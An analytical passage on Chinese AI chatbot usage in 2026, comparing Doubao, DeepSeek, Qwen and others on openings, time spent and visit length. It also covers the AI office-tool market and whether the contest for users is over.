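| Doubao, minutes | 143.7 | 132.5 | −7.8% |
| DeepSeek, minutes | 124.8 | 136.7 | +9.5% |

DeepSeek therefore passed Doubao in time per user, though Doubao's users still opened their app more often. Both months have 30 days, so month length does not affect the comparison.

Average use of Doubao fell between June and September, but multiplying it by the number of users gives a 3% rise in total openings, from about 29.3 billion to 30.2 billion. Total time rose by only about 1%, from 915 million to 925 million hours. That rise is too small to be certain, because a slight overcount in September would turn it into a fall.

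An average can also fall because newcomers use the app less than existing users, as they did during the February giveaways, even if no existing user changes their habits. The following table compares two extreme explanations that both exactly match QuestMobile's reported averages. It assumes that all of June's users stayed.

| Explanation | June's 382 million users, in September | The 37 million newcomers, in September |
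|---|---|---|
| Existing users kept their habits | 76.7 openings, 143.7 minutes | About 24 openings, 17 minutes |
| Everyone used Doubao equally | 72.0 openings, 132.5 minutes | 72.0 openings, 132.5 minutes |

The newcomers could plausibly have opened Doubao 24 times each, since Kimi's users averaged 26.2. It is less plausible that they spent only 17 minutes each, because that is about 40 seconds per opening, less than half the length of Doubao's usual visit. Light newcomers could therefore explain the fall in frequency, but probably not the whole fall in time spent.

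If some of June's users left, more than 37 million people must have joined, and each of them could have spent longer in the app than the calculation implies. June may also have been an unusually busy month, since it included Doubao's record day.

QuestMobile could determine whether newcomers caused the decline in frequency of use by reporting how often people who used Doubao in June opened it in September. If their use was stable, the newcomers caused the decline. Grouping users by the month they joined would allow the same comparison over longer periods. Even the median frequency would help, because very light users affect it less than they affect the average.

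The same caution applies to DeepSeek's rising averages. When an app loses occasional users, its average rises even if the remaining users don't use it more. DeepSeek's new models may have given people more reason to stay, but we can't tell from its averages without knowing how many users it had in the same month.

### Visits of about two minutes

In September, the average visit (time spent divided by openings) lasted 1 minute 50 seconds on Doubao and 2 minutes 4 seconds on DeepSeek. Since June, Doubao's visits had become about 2 seconds shorter and DeepSeek's about 4 seconds longer.

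The 14-second difference is weak evidence for the common view that people ask Doubao quick everyday questions and take longer problems to DeepSeek. Users may spend part of a longer visit waiting for a reasoning model to finish. And if someone leaves the app to copy a text and then returns, a tracker may count two visits. An average of two minutes must also cover visits of very different lengths, from a glance at the weather to an hour of voice chat.

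Doubao and DeepSeek users have become more alike in how often they open the apps. In March 2025, iResearch found that people opened Doubao twice as often per device as DeepSeek. By September 2026, Doubao's lead was only 9% in QuestMobile's data. DeepSeek had by then lost many of the people who tried it out of curiosity in early 2025.

Other rivals were much further behind. Yuanbao's users opened it an average of 38.7 times in September, and Qwen's and Ernie's fewer than 20 times each. If Qwen still had about 167 million users, they opened it at most 3.3 billion times that month, compared with 30.2 billion for Doubao. On that assumption, Doubao was opened at least nine times as often as Qwen but had only about two and a half times as many users. DeepSeek had fewer users than Qwen in June but was very likely second in total opens.

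This comparison is a little unfair to Qwen, which Alibaba designed partly for placing orders quickly. But it suggests that most of the users Qwen gained in February had not made it their everyday chatbot. Xsignal's counts support this. Qwen rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million before recovering to more than 200 million in June.

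Doubao also accounted for most of the use of AI-native apps. The average user of these apps opened them 92.7 times in May and spent 183 minutes in them, according to TechNode. These averages are higher than those of any single chatbot because many people use several. Across 499 million users, that is 46 billion openings and 1.5 billion hours. Doubao's June use equals about 60% of both totals, and using its smaller May audience instead gives nearly the same share.

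### Third place in office tools

ByteDance was weaker in AI tools for work. It released Doubao Work, its agent for office tasks, as a separate product on 25 August. In October, Doubao Work had less than half as many monthly users as Alibaba's Qwen Office, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

| Product | Owner | MAU on all devices, October 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
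| Qwen Office | Alibaba | 46.7 |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 36.7 |
| Doubao Work | ByteDance | 19.3 |
| All AI office tools | – | 193 |

The category had grown by 84.4% since July, which implies about 105 million users then. Doubao Work was only two months old in October, so third place was a decent start, but it had less than 5% as many users as the Doubao app. The size of that app and the advertising space on Douyin had not given ByteDance an immediate lead in office work, perhaps because companies choose software more carefully than people choose a free chatbot. ByteDance could also promote its tool through its own workplace software, Feishu, as Alibaba and Tencent could through theirs.

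The race looks closer in the companies' own daily figures. Tencent announced more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy in early November, and ByteDance announced more than 8 million for Doubao Work on 18 November, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. These figures are 27% of QuestMobile's October count of monthly users for WorkBuddy and 41% of its count for Doubao Work. Doubao Work's percentage may be higher because its customers used it on more days, but the app may also have grown in November, and companies' own counts tend to be higher than QuestMobile's.

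Tencent was also ahead in revenue. It put WorkBuddy's annualised revenue at more than $500 million, compared with 2 billion yuan (about $290 million) from Doubao Work's business customers. Tencent extrapolated its figure from a single week of sales, so the figure would be too high if that week was unusually good.

In November ByteDance tried to make it easier to switch to Doubao Work. It added workspaces for 21 professional fields, including finance, medicine and education, and let users import their conversations from ChatGPT and Claude Code, according to 凤凰网. On 12 November it also added competitors' models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). 吕 noted that each model uses up the customer's allowance at a different rate. Tencent had done much the same in February 2025, when it added DeepSeek's R1 to Yuanbao. ByteDance was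 apparently willing to give up some use of its own models to keep customers in its product.

### Whether the contest for users is over

QuestMobile concluded in its autumn report that the "entrance war", the contest to be the app through which people reach AI, was nearly over. In its view, companies had moved from attracting users to getting them to interact often. The winners were self-contained apps and assistants built into a system that can complete a task from start to finish, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

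The second half of this claim is easier to accept than the first. Qwen has many users but they seldom open it, which shows that a large audience can mean little. Revenue is even less closely tied to audience size. AICPB counted 988 million monthly users for ChatGPT in May and 36 million for Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion and OpenAI's $24 billion, 第一财经 reported. Moonshot made a similar choice in the summer, when its new Kimi K3 model attracted more demand than its computers could handle. It restricted some consumer services and gave priority to paying customers.

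Doubao's user base was still growing fast. By September it had just added 37 million users in three months, and about two-thirds of China's 1.281 billion mobile internet users still did not use it. The ranking of the apps below Doubao was also still changing. Yuanbao had lost users for two months in a row and dropped below 100 million by June in Xsignal's count.

QuestMobile has been too early before, when it declared the chatbot phase over in mid-2025. Doubao's audience has more than tripled since then. Twice in two years, a rival gained more than 80 million users within a few months, first DeepSeek by releasing a new model and then Qwen by giving away milk tea. Neither gain could have been predicted from the previous month's rankings.

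Assistants built into phones are the least certain part of the forecast. Many app owners have refused to let Doubao's phone assistant operate their apps, so it cannot complete many of the tasks that QuestMobile's argument depends on.
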